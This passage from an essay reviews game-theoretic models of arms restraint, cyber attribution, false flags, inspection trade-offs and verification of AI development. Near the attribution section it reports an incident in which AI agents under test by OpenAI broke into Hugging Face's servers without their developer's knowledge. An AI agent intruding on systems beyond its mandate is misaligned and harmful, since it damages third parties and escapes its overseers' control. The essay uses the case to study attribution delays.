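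*The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner) reports that a real bidding ring hid the winning bid from the designated losers when it worried about defection, because a firm that did not know the bid could not be sure of undercutting it. In *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026), a pricing algorithm observes demand or costs and maximises the firms' joint profit by disclosing only some of that information.

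For arms restraint, this argument is a reason to hide the circumstances that make an attack tempting, such as a gap in air defences or a week when the crews are on leave, but not to hide violations. Kandori's signal concerns past actions, and more detail about those does not help anyone time the next violation. A surveillance system that reveals both past actions and current vulnerabilities could make violations easier to punish but also more profitable, and the net effect depends on how much vulnerability varies over time.

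### Slight doubt about the value of peace

In the models so far, both states know exactly what peace is worth to each of them. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) shows that the conditions for peace change if the states are even slightly uncertain about these values.

In their model, two groups choose in each period between peace and a surprise attack, and any attack starts a war with fixed expected payoffs. Let P be the value of permanent peace, F the payoff from striking first, W the payoff if both strike at once, and S the payoff to the victim of a surprise attack. When both groups know these values, peace is possible if P is at least F. S doesn't affect this condition because neither group expects to be attacked.

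In the noisy version, each group gets its own very accurate but imperfect reading of what peace is worth in the current period. Occasionally the true value is so low that attacking is best whatever the other group does. A group whose reading is just above that level worries that the other's reading is just below it, and so attacks too. The same worry leads groups with slightly higher readings to attack, and so on up to a cut-off where peace is worth enough to outweigh the risk. A group exactly at the cut-off thinks the other is about equally likely to be above or below it, however accurate the readings are. Peace therefore holds only if it is the better choice against an opponent that attacks half the time, which requires P + S to exceed F + W.

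In the arms game, a state that shows restraint while its rival arms gets 0 for one period, whereas each gets 1 if both arm. Taking this difference into account raises the required δ from 0.5 to 0.6. At δ = 0.55, peace is possible with full knowledge because P (6.67) exceeds F (6.22), but it collapses under the slightest doubt because P + S (7.89) is less than F + W (8.44). Making the instruments even more accurate does not bring the threshold back to 0.5, but a single reading that both sides received together would, since neither would have to guess what the other had seen.

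Under full knowledge, more destructive weapons on both sides always strengthen deterrence, because they lower F. Under slight doubt, they do so only if they lower F + W − S, and a weapon that is especially harmful to the victim of a surprise attack may raise that sum. The figures below are invented to show the pattern, with P equal to 10.

| Weapons on both sides | F | W | S | F + W − S | Peace under slight doubt? |
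|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | Yes |
| Medium | 7 | 4 | 0 | 11 | No |
| Extremely destructive | −18 | −19 | −20 | −17 | Yes |

Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest that this could reconcile the belief that nuclear weapons helped keep the peace in the Cold War with the belief that semi-automatic weapons fuel civil wars in Africa. They do not test this explanation against data.

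Inequality in strength can help for a related reason. A much stronger group has little to fear from a surprise attack, and a much weaker one gains little by launching one, so neither has much reason to attack out of fear. When both sides have full knowledge, inequality only makes the stronger side more tempted to attack. Even when they are in doubt, the weaker side must keep enough weapons to make an unprovoked attack unattractive.

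The model also covers outsiders who step in to stop a war. If they act before the attacker gains anything, peace holds whenever it is worth more than the settlement they impose. Late intervention can make peace harder to sustain by sparing the attacker a long punishment. Suppose peacekeepers arrive after one period and impose a settlement worth 2 per period to each side. In the arms game with full knowledge, this raises the required δ from 0.5 to about 0.67.

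But if a surprise attack does lasting damage, so that its victim gets −2 in every later period, then without intervention slight doubt makes peace impossible at any δ. If peacekeepers arrive after one period, peace becomes possible again once δ is above 0.75, because the promise of rescue makes striking first less necessary. If the victim can soon retaliate effectively, however, late intervention still does more harm than good. Superintelligent policing that stops attacks quickly but not instantly could therefore encourage or discourage war, depending on how long the advantage of surprise lasts.

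### When visible arms fail to prevent war

*Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) models two countries that, in each period, choose their levels of arms at the same time, observe each other's choice exactly, and then choose war or peace. Arming uses resources that the country could have consumed, and the winner of a war takes part of the loser's future income.

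In one of their examples, the winner takes half of the loser's income, the loser keeps nothing, and δ is 0.5. A country's chance of winning equals its share of total arms. If a war costs each side more than half of a period's resources, neither side arms, and peace lasts. If it costs less than an eighth, they arm and fight at once, partly to avoid paying for arms in future. If the cost is between an eighth and a half, the chance of war in each period is above zero but below one in every equilibrium.

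These wars occur even under perfect visibility because no fixed level of arms is stable. When both countries are heavily armed, either can save money by cutting its forces slightly, since the other would still find war too costly. When both are lightly armed, either can gain by building a large force and attacking. So each country has to choose its arms level unpredictably. A country that chooses a "dove" level never attacks and is sometimes attacked, while one that chooses a "hawk" level attacks doves. Jackson and Morelli prove that there must also be "deterrent" levels, which a country would not choose against weaker opponents but which keep hawks from attacking.

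If countries have become better at settling disputes, the model predicts more disputes, more variation in military size and fewer wars. Data on conflicts between 1816 and 2000 show all three trends, but the fall in wars is only weakly significant, and the world changed in many other ways over that time.

Two of the model's assumptions limit what we can conclude from it about surveillance. Countries in the model ignore history, so they cannot sustain restraint by threatening to resume arming, as they could in a repeated game. They also choose their arms simultaneously. In an earlier model by Powell, countries take turns, so each can respond to the other's build-up before the other changes its forces again, and peace lasts. The important difference is whether a country can see a build-up and respond before the attack comes. Surveillance that detects arming in progress, combined with factories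 that can quickly increase production, would move the world closer to Powell's model.

Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens (2023), in *Why Does the Folk Theorem Do Not Seem to Work*, restore the threat of punishment. They ask why long-lasting disarmed peace is so rare when states are few, long-lived and able to plan. All information in their model is public. Two countries dispute a prize in every period, and their shares depend on their relative arms. In a one-off contest, each spends a quarter of the prize on arms. In the repeated game, disarmed peace is possible if the discount factor δ is at least 2/3. Less patient countries can still agree on low levels of arms, and at δ = 0.5 each needs to spend only about 3 per cent of the prize.

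Changing stakes make restraint harder, since cheating is most tempting when the prize is large. If the prize is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the countries can stay disarmed at all times only if δ is at least 0.75. If δ is between about 0.54 and 0.75, they arm when the stakes are high and disarm when the stakes fall. Both sides understand why, so the build-up does not trigger a war. An observer who saw only the weapons might mistake the build-up for the breakdown of an agreement.

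The more damaging change is to let the winner of a war occasionally remove the loser permanently, at an extra cost, and keep the whole prize from then on. Patience supports restraint in the standard game, but here it makes war attractive, because a patient country puts more weight on what it would gain after victory. Suppose a war leaves 80 per cent of that period's prize intact and elimination costs 4.8 times the prize. Disarmed peace is then possible only if δ is between about 0.67 and 0.8. Above 0.8, the countries fight as soon as the opportunity arises. If elimination costs only twice the prize, no level of patience allows lasting disarmed peace.

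Surveillance cannot solve this, since both sides already see everything. A state that has destroyed its rival no longer faces anyone who could punish it, just as in the gunslingers' problem. If the loser eventually recovers, very patient countries can again sustain permanent peace. For less patient countries, Caro-Burnett and colleagues find an equilibrium that cycles through disarmament, armed peace and war. They designed the model to produce patterns like those in history, so the resemblance is weak evidence that its explanation is correct. Still, the model shows that ending wars between patient states may depend less on watching them than on making it impossible for one to eliminate another, or very damaging to the one that does.

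## Attribution when there are several suspects

Attribution means identifying who committed a detected attack. In the arms games above, a state always knows who broke the agreement because it has only one rival, but a government that finds a hostile program in its military computers may have a dozen suspects. Baliga and colleagues show that when there are several suspects, each one's behaviour changes how much blame falls on the others. Simply multiplying the penalty by the chance of blaming the right party raises the single-suspect threshold for deterrence but leaves out this effect.

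### Attackers, signals and mistakes

The model has n potential attackers and one defender. With probability γ, one attacker picked at random gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a signal and decides whom to retaliate against, if anyone. The signal represents all the available evidence, such as which systems the attacker targeted, where its servers were and how it wrote its code. One possible signal is that nothing unusual has happened, and the defender never retaliates after seeing it.

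The defender can make three kinds of mistake. A false alarm is a sign of attack when nobody attacked. In 2018 the US Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database, but the hackers were simulating one for the party's Michigan branch. A detection failure is an attack that looks like normal activity. While the Stuxnet worm was wrecking Iranian centrifuges, the Iranians blamed faulty parts and incompetent engineers. Misidentification means blaming the wrong attacker. In 1998 three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel broke into the Pentagon's networks. The Pentagon blamed Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from.

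Attacker i gains xi from an attack and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender loses K when an attack occurs. Retaliating against i gives the defender a payoff of yi if i is guilty and yi − 1 if i is innocent. Since yi is between 0 and 1, the defender wants to hit the guilty and spare the innocent. K is larger than yi, so the defender would rather prevent an attack than avenge it. Each player knows its own x or y, and the others know only how likely the different values are.

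The defender retaliates against i if its belief that i is guilty exceeds 1 − yi. Let pi be the chance that i attacks when it has an opportunity, qi(s) the chance of signal s if i attacks, and q0(s) the chance of that signal if nobody does. By Bayes' rule, the defender's belief that i is guilty is

βi(s) = γ·pi·qi(s) / [γ·Σ pj·qj(s) + (n − γ·Σ pj)·q0(s)],

where the sums run over all attackers. Attacker i, for its part, compares xi with the amount by which attacking raises its risk of retaliation. If ri(s) is the chance that the defender retaliates against i after signal s, that amount is the sum of [qi(s) − q0(s)]·ri(s) over all signals. Only the increase matters, because an innocent state may suffer retaliation too.

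### Why one attacker's aggression encourages the rest

Suppose the defender notices every attack and never has a false alarm, but has no evidence of who was responsible. Two attackers, A and B, get equally many opportunities, and each uses 10 per cent of them to attack. After an attack, each is guilty with probability 0.5. If A starts to attack at 30 per cent of its opportunities, the probability that B is guilty falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 0.25.

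Suppose that yi is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The chance of retaliation against a suspect then equals the defender's belief that it is guilty. B used to attack only for a gain above 0.5, but now 0.25 is enough. As B attacks more often, the defender suspects it more. If B's possible gains range evenly from 0 to about 0.56, and A attacks 30 per cent of the time whatever the response, B ends up attacking about 23 per cent of the time and receiving 43 per cent of the blame. B's attack rate has more than doubled, although its aims and the defender's instruments have not changed.

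Alexander Wolitzky, one of the model's designers, gave a real-world example in MIT News' *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy*. If the United States always retaliates first against Russia and China, he said, "this gives North Korea and Iran impunity to engage in cyberattacks". Similarly, if a defender ignored its quieter adversaries because they rarely attack, and attributed every attack to the most aggressive state, the others could attack without facing retaliation. When the evidence is equally good for every attacker, the more aggressive ones still attack more often in equilibrium. But their reputation exposes them to more retaliation, so the gap is smaller than their aims alone would produce.

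Baliga and colleagues prove that their model always has exactly one equilibrium, even though each attacker encourages the others. By contrast, some economic models of crime waves have both a quiet equilibrium and a violent one, because more crime overstretches the police and so makes further crime safer. Suppose there were a second equilibrium with more attacks in Baliga and colleagues' model, and consider the attacker whose rate rises by the largest proportion. Blame depends on relative attack rates, so this attacker would be at least as suspect as before after every signal, and would face at least as much retaliation. It would therefore have no reason to attack more, which contradicts the assumption. For example, if all the attackers doubled their rates, none could hide behind the others any better than before, and alarms would be more believable because a smaller share of them would be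 false.

### Better evidence that deters

Fewer false alarms always strengthen deterrence. In the example with two attackers who each attack 10 per cent of the time, suppose that in every period one of the two has an opportunity, and that the alarm goes off in 5 per cent of quiet periods. After an alarm, each attacker is guilty with probability 0.34, compared with 0.5 without false alarms, and an attack is worthwhile for any gain above about 0.33. If false alarms fall to 1 per cent, the required gain rises to about 0.45. An alarm is then stronger evidence of an attack, and an attacker that holds back is less likely to suffer retaliation because of a false alarm, so it has more to lose by attacking.

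Better detection also helps if identifiability stays the same, meaning that the newly detected attacks are as easy to attribute as the old ones. In that case, the defender's beliefs depend only on the ratio of the detection rate to the false alarm rate, so doubling the detection rate has the same effect on them as halving the false alarm rate. Better detection helps, too, if the evidence from the newly detected attacks would never lead the defender to blame anyone but the attacker.

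A less obvious improvement is to replace misidentification with non-detection. Suppose that some of A's attacks produce evidence too weak for the defender to retaliate against A. Detecting these attacks doesn't deter A, and it makes similar evidence from B's attacks less convincing, so the defender would do better not to detect them. After its mistake in 1998, for example, the Pentagon might have hesitated to respond to a real Iraqi attack that looked like the teenagers' work. If its sensors had missed amateur intrusions, the remaining alarms would have been stronger evidence of an Iraqi attack.

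### Better evidence that backfires

Detecting more attacks can therefore weaken deterrence if the newly detected ones are hard to attribute. In an example from the paper, the defender retaliates only when it is more than 75 per cent sure of the culprit. A gains 1 from an attack with probability 0.8 and 0.5 otherwise. B gains either 1 or 0.25, with equal probability. Two thirds of A's attacks look like A's, and the defender misses the rest. B's attacks are equally likely to look like A's, look like B's or go unnoticed. The defender then buys a sensor that detects every attack by A, but the attacks it would previously have missed now look like B's.

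| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of A's attacks that the defender misses | 33% | 0% |
| Chance that A is guilty when the evidence points to A | 76% | 67% |
| Chance that B is guilty when the evidence points to B | 100% | 50% |
| How often A attacks when it can | 80% | 100% |
| How often B attacks when it can | 50% | 100% |

At first, A and B attack only when they stand to gain 1. With the new sensor, evidence against B is no longer conclusive. If attack rates stayed the same, B would be guilty only 38 per cent of the time when the evidence pointed to it. The defender therefore stops retaliating against B, and B attacks at every opportunity. More of the attacks that look like A's are now B's, so the defender's confidence in A's guilt also drops below 75 per cent. The defender then stops retaliating against A too, and A also attacks whenever it can.

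The other danger is seeking too much certainty, and it arises even with a single suspect. Suppose suspicious traffic from North Korean servers accompanies three quarters of North Korean attacks and one quarter of quiet periods. North Korea gains a third as much from an attack as it would lose from retaliation, and the United States retaliates only if it is at least 50 per cent sure. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks 25 per cent of the time. American analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, and find it in a quarter of all attacks. Suspicious traffic without the snippet now looks more like a false alarm, so the United States is less willing to act on it, and North Korea's attack rate rises to 33 per cent. The United States is worse off overall, even though it punishes more accurately.

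In this example, a modest improvement in analysts' ability to find the snippet increases attacks, but a larger one stops them. If analysts can find it in a fraction f of attacks, North Korea attacks with probability 0.25/(1 − f) as long as f is below one third, so its attack rate climbs to nearly 38 per cent as f approaches one third. Above one third, certain retaliation after a snippet is enough to deter North Korea, even if weaker evidence never leads to retaliation.

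These results assume that attackers know how good the defender's instruments are. A secret improvement can only help the defender, since it makes retaliation more accurate without changing anyone's behaviour. Baliga and colleagues consider complete secrecy unrealistic and expect the same effects if attackers have a rough idea of what the defender can see.

### False flags

Some attackers try to shift the blame to states with bad reputations. American officials say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked computers at the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics. The US National Security Agency also reported that Russian hackers had used Iranian tools in the Middle East. These cases don't show how many attacks would have gone ahead if the attackers had been unable to shift the blame.

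In an extension of the model, one attacker can imitate the others. It imitates a state more often if that state is more aggressive or easier to copy and, less obviously, if the state's own attacks are easier to detect and identify. Suppose that C and D each attack 20 per cent of the time, and that the defender detects 90 per cent of C's attacks and 50 per cent of D's, always attributing them correctly. A third state attacks 10 per cent of the time and can copy either of them perfectly. The third state has more reason to copy C, because C's own attacks produce more evidence against C than D's do against D. But if it always copied C, the defender would never suspect that evidence against D was fake, so copying D would be safe. The third state therefore copies C about 64 per cent of the time and D about 36 per cent. The defender then puts the chance that the evidence is fake at 26 per cent,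 whether it points to C or D.

A state that is easy to identify attracts imitators, and it can then plausibly blame them for its own attacks. In 2009, investigators traced GhostNet, a large spying operation, to computers in China, but could not rule out that another state was operating there to mislead them. Baliga and colleagues suggest that fear of false flags helps explain why the United States has been slow to retaliate for attacks that it traces to China. The United States has other reasons to avoid a fight with China, so this explanation is hard to test.

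### Deciding in advance whom to punish

Without commitment, the defender chooses its response after the attack, when it is too late to deter that attack. If the defender can commit to a response beforehand, it retaliates more often after at least some signals, and every attacker attacks less often or equally often. The earlier doubt about whether governments can make such commitments applies here too. Baliga and colleagues think governments have some ability to make them, since a military can publish a doctrine and penalise commanders who depart from it, or authorise commanders in advance to respond without asking civilian leaders.

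The best policy increases retaliation after only some signals. In one example with a single attacker, a weak signal is equally likely whether or not an attack has occurred, while a strong signal is three times as likely after an attack. If the defender cannot commit to a policy in advance, it retaliates half the time after either signal, and the attacker attacks at every opportunity. If it can commit, it retaliates three quarters of the time after the strong signal and never after the weak one, and the attacker attacks at only half its opportunities. Retaliating after the weak signal does not deter attacks, because attacking does not make that signal more likely. Once attacks are rarer, the weak signal is also more likely to be a false alarm.

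This counts against a proposal by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake, two American writers on cyberwar, to hold governments responsible for any cyberattack that comes from their territory. Under that rule, the United States could have punished the wrong country in 1998.

An extra threat has the most effect on an attacker that is close to indifferent about attacking and whose attacks leave clear evidence. The defender should therefore not necessarily concentrate its threats on the most aggressive states, as the US cyber strategy of 2018 did with Russia and China. In the earlier example, A attacks 30 per cent of the time whatever the response, so threatening it more severely achieves nothing, but a slightly higher risk of retaliation might deter B. Commitment also weakens the link between attackers. If A's growing aggression draws retaliation away from B, each attack by B harms the defender more,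 which gives the defender a new reason to deter B.

A defender may also want to rule out mild responses, because it might use them in place of harsher ones that deter more. Suppose its only weapon does an attacker 1 unit of harm. The defender gains 0.5 from using it but loses 1 if it hits the wrong target, so a defender that is 60 per cent sure of the culprit expects a net gain of 0.5 − 0.4, or 0.1. It then acquires a milder weapon that does the attacker only 0.2 units of harm, and from which the defender gains 0.3 but loses 0.2 if it hits the wrong target. At the same level of confidence, the expected net gain is 0.22, so the defender uses the milder weapon and the attacker faces a fifth of the punishment. Adding a more destructive weapon never weakens deterrence in the model, but the model leaves out some serious objections to such weapons, including the danger of making it normal to use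 nuclear weapons first.

### As attribution becomes perfect

Perfect attribution splits the problem into separate contests between the defender and each potential attacker. A potential attacker faces retaliation if and only if it attacks, so it can't avoid blame because there are other suspects or use a false flag to frame one of them.

Most of this benefit comes before attribution is perfect. In the earlier example, A attacks 30 per cent of the time whatever the response, and B attacks 23 per cent of the time when the evidence doesn't indicate who was responsible. If the evidence points to the right attacker nine times in ten, B's rate falls to about 5 per cent, and if it does so 99 times in 100, to about 0.4 per cent. B never stops attacking while some misidentification remains, because if it did, the defender would attribute every attack to A, and B could attack without risk. But B's attack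 rate falls roughly in line with the error rate, unlike the conflict in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of successive generations.

With perfect attribution, B stops attacking because it would lose 1 from retaliation and can never gain more than about 0.56. A still attacks 30 per cent of the time. Better evidence cannot deter an attacker whose gain exceeds its loss from retaliation. The model also assumes that retaliation is credible, which it may not be against a strong culprit.

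Baliga and colleagues also raise a possibility outside their model. If every state can both attack and defend, a state that retaliates against the wrong country may provoke it to strike back, and the conflict can spread. But if the innocent country can't tell who hit it, it may do nothing, which would stop the conflict from spreading. Better attribution would prevent the original mistake, but it would also let every victim know whom to hit back. Baliga and colleagues leave open which effect would be larger.

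Even accurate attribution may take time. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not know at first that its agents were responsible. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company could not name the model behind them. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Its AI Models Were Behind Autonomous Cyberattack On Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive had said at the time that the attack seemed to come from a leading AI laboratory. That narrowed the suspects to a few companies.

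On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected its own data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and on 20 July it found evidence linking them to the intrusion, nine days after they began running commands on the servers. OpenAI publicly acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible (OpenAI, 2026).

The two companies cooperated, and nobody was considering a military response. Between hostile states, nine days could be long enough for the victim to retaliate against the wrong country. A government in OpenAI's position on 17 July could have denied responsibility in good faith and been wrong, so even an honest denial would have been weak evidence of innocence. The case also differs from the model, in which an attacker weighs its gain against the risk of retaliation, because OpenAI never decided to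 attack Hugging Face. The threat of punishment could have prevented the intrusion only by making OpenAI contain its agents more carefully.

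## When proof of compliance helps the enemy

In the late 1990s, Iraq kept UN weapons inspectors out of some of its most sensitive buildings, even though it had already suspended the programmes they were looking for. An inspector looking for banned weapons also sees where the guards stand and who gives them orders. Information proving that a state complies with a deal may therefore also help the observer win a war against it, a problem known as the transparency–security trade-off. Most of the models so far leave out this risk, so in them a state that means to comply has little reason to object to inspection.

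Coe and Vaynman (2019) model the trade-off in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They begin with a puzzle much like Fearon's. Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, yet rivals could often have kept the same balance of power for less by agreeing on limits. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain why they rarely agree, because a state that wants to be believed can open its bases and factories to inspection.

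### A deal without inspections

In the model, state A and state B divide a prize worth 1 in every period, and only B can arm. In each period, A either offers B a share or ends the game by taking a costly action against B, such as an invasion, sanctions or a build-up of its own. B decides whether to open itself to inspection and whether to accept the offer. If B accepts, it can then invest in arms at a cost of k. The investment succeeds with probability λ, in which case everyone finds out at once and A has to offer B more from then on. If the investment fails, A detects the attempt with probability τc when B is closed to inspection and with a higher probability, τo, when B is open. There are no false alarms.

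Without a deal, B arms and stays closed, and A either tolerates this or attacks. The online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, by Coe and Vaynman, explains that B stays closed only because openness would help A in a conflict. B isn't trying to hide that it is arming, since both sides expect that.

In a deal, A gives B a larger share for as long as it sees no sign of arming. A deal without inspections is possible if

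δ[λ + τc(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(WnB − VpB).

The right-hand side is what B stands to gain by cheating. WnB is what B could expect from a conflict once armed, and VpB is what it gets if A catches and punishes it. B receives the difference with probability λ, one period later, and the attempt lowers its payoff by k. S, on the left, is the surplus the deal creates by avoiding arming and conflict, so it is the most A can offer B as a reward for complying. B loses this reward if its attempt succeeds, because everyone then sees the new weapons, or if the attempt fails and A detects it. The expression in square brackets is the probability that B loses the reward in either way.

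Suppose S = 1, δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, k = 0.1 and WnB − VpB = 4. The right-hand side is 0.26 and the left is 0.09 + 0.81τc, so τc must be at least about 0.21, which means A needs to catch only about one failed attempt in five. If B could arm faster, with λ at 0.15, the threshold would rise to about 0.40. The threshold also depends on how much cheating would change the balance of power. Coe and Vaynman note that a ban on nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few secret bombs change the balance more when a state is supposed to have none.

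### When inspections help the inspector fight

Suppose A's own intelligence services would detect only 5 per cent of attempts. B could open up enough to raise that to 21 per cent, and there would be a deal if inspectors learned nothing else of military value. Coe and Vaynman prove that without the trade-off a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, and that monitoring never has to be perfect. But they assume that each period is short enough for A to react before B has made much progress. With λ above about 0.28 in the example, B would cheat even if A detected every failed attempt.

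When inspections do help A in a conflict, a deal has to meet two conditions. One is the earlier inequality with τo in place of τc, and with punishment payoffs that allow for an attack on B while it is open. This sets a minimum level of openness. The other sets a maximum:

1 + δWoA − k + δ[λWnB + (1 − λ)VcB] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

Here WoA is A's payoff from a conflict with an open B, and VcB is B's payoff when there is no deal. The total value of the prize, on the right, must be enough to give each side at least what it could get by openly breaking the deal. A could break it by using what its inspectors had learned to attack, and B could break it by expelling the inspectors and arming.

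Suppose a conflict is worth 8 to A and 1 to B when B is closed, and 5 to B once it has armed. These figures fit the earlier example, since the whole prize is worth 10 at δ = 0.9. B could expect about 1.29 from expelling the inspectors and arming (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.1/0.9). The deal must give B at least that much, which leaves at most 8.71 for A. A will do better to attack if inspections raise its payoff from a conflict above 8.71.

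In the table, A's advantage grows steadily as detection rises above 5 per cent, and B loses whatever A gains.

| | Mild trade-off | Severe trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| A's gain in a conflict for each extra 10 points of detection | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Lowest detection rate that stops B from cheating | 26% | 34% |
| Highest detection rate that is safe for B | 41% | 23% |
| Is a deal possible? | Yes, between 26% and 41% | No |

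In the severe case, any inspection thorough enough to deter B would tempt A to attack. The minimum inspection needed to deter B is also higher than in the mild case, because A would do better in a conflict and so insists on a larger share, which leaves less to offer B for complying. With these figures, that minimum equals the most inspection that wouldn't tempt A when the gain per 10 points is about 0.3.

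A commitment problem prevents agreement. A cannot credibly promise to ignore what its inspectors learn, so B keeps them out, and A cannot tell whether B is arming. When both sides can arm, a severe trade-off on either side is enough to prevent an agreement. The model simplifies by assuming that B regains its secrecy when it expels the inspectors. In practice, A would remember what it had learned, at least until B moved or changed what the inspectors had seen.

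### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It had hidden much of its nuclear programme from American intelligence before the Gulf War, so the United States had good reason to want thorough inspections. Iraq most often obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office. That agency both concealed the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam. The United States, meanwhile, was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding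 weapons.

This is good evidence that the trade-off explains Iraq's behaviour. Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off. That is harder to establish, because it assumes that the American government would have left Saddam in power once it was sure he had no such weapons.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections, since spies and reporters could see a battleship under construction. They failed to agree on limits for land and air forces, which they could build up quickly from conscripts and civilian aircraft factories. France insisted on inspections for these forces, and Britain refused. The Admiralty warned that inspectors would find some stocks of war material "dangerously low". Britain worried mainly that France might then stop trusting the British guarantee against a German attack.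 In the model, inspection is dangerous because the inspecting state may use what it learns against the state it inspects, but Britain did not expect a French attack. American fears that Japanese inspectors would discover too much about the defences of the Philippines fit the model better.

The talks that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles come closest to a controlled comparison of more and less revealing inspections. In the first round, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. American officials later nicknamed this the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. It would also have let them into plants that made stealth aircraft and radar, and the CIA recommended dropping inspections altogether. In the second round, the Americans suggested a scanner at the gate of a single Soviet missile factory.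 The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 had the same first stage but different second stages, so the scanner could tell them apart by measuring the second stage inside its canister. The rivals and the weapons were the same in both rounds, but the second round's inspections revealed less, and the two sides signed.

The Soviet leadership had changed too. Mikhail Gorbachev's colleagues had come to think that the generals opposed inspections largely to hide disorganisation. When the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces in 1986, the chief of the general staff objected that foreigners would "see all that shame". Egel and Vaynman (2021) conclude in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that a government's view of what it needs to keep secret can shift. This makes the theory harder to test, because if perceptions can change so much while the secrets stay the same, researchers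 could easily call the trade-off severe whenever talks failed and mild whenever they succeeded. Coe and Vaynman guard against this by relying on what officials wrote at the time. They also found, however, that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse.

Coe and Vaynman calculate from inflation-adjusted military spending that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. This figure measures the size of the races, not how much of the spending would have stopped if inspections had been harmless. There were often other obstacles to agreement. A freeze on missile numbers in 1964, for example, would have left the Soviet Union behind. Coe and Vaynman also picked the cases for their variety, so the cases are not a random sample of failed talks. The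 documents show that officials often worried about the trade-off, but not how many agreements it prevented.

### Which technologies are hardest to inspect

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask why some weapons are easier to control than others when nearly all military technology has civilian uses. They focus on two properties of the technology. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. When it is low, inspectors need more access to reach a given detection rate. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, each visit reveals more about other things, so A's payoff from a conflict in the earlier model rises faster with τo. Each property can be high or low, which gives four combinations.

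| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles after about 1970: agreements with several kinds of monitoring | Warships, aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since about 1970: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe graded 24 technologies across 29 episodes, since some technologies changed category over time. Five episodes fell into the bottom right-hand combination, which they call the "dead zone". Only the Biological Weapons Convention limited any of these, and it has serious verification problems. Civilian and military uses of nuclear material are also hard to tell apart, because the same plant can make fuel for a reactor or a bomb. But inspectors at a nuclear plant learn little about a country's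 tanks or aircraft, which helps explain why so many states let them in.

Limits on weapons in space became harder to agree on as satellites changed. Early satellites had few uses and were easy to identify, and in 1967 the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections. By the late 1970s, armies and businesses depended on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with one to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might reveal too much about American space systems.

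Vaynman and Volpe also explain some of Coe and Vaynman's evidence differently. The superpowers failed to freeze missile numbers in 1964 but agreed on limits in 1972, which Coe and Vaynman attribute to better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the missiles had become easier to identify because they had moved into silos, while space rockets still stood on large open launch sites. Both changes would have raised τc, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

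The grades are the researchers' own judgements, and 16 of the 29 episodes are in a single category, so the pattern is suggestive rather than precise. Vaynman and Volpe expect artificial intelligence to fall in the dead zone, because military and civilian systems will look alike and be used in nearly everything. They suggest that states might do better to limit how others use AI than what others build. Under such limits, states could respond only after the harm was done, and would need to know who did it.

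### A narrower target for AI agreements

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this pessimism about AI in general but not about projects to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect such a project to need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and they argue it would have few ties to the rest of the economy until it succeeded. A state could also keep the computers that train such systems apart from those that run AI for its armed forces, so inspecting one set would reveal little about the other. In the model, this separation lowers WoA.

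They also argue that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough, because racing to superintelligence is so dangerous that each state would rather hold back if it expected the other to do so too. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This threshold depends heavily on the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff were 9.5 instead of 2, the required chance would be two in three, and if it were above 10, a state would race even if it were certain its rival was holding back.

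Data centres may also be harder to classify than Katzke and Futerman suggest. The largest ones train commercial models as well, so a satellite picture doesn't show whether the work inside breaks an agreement. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with much less computing power.

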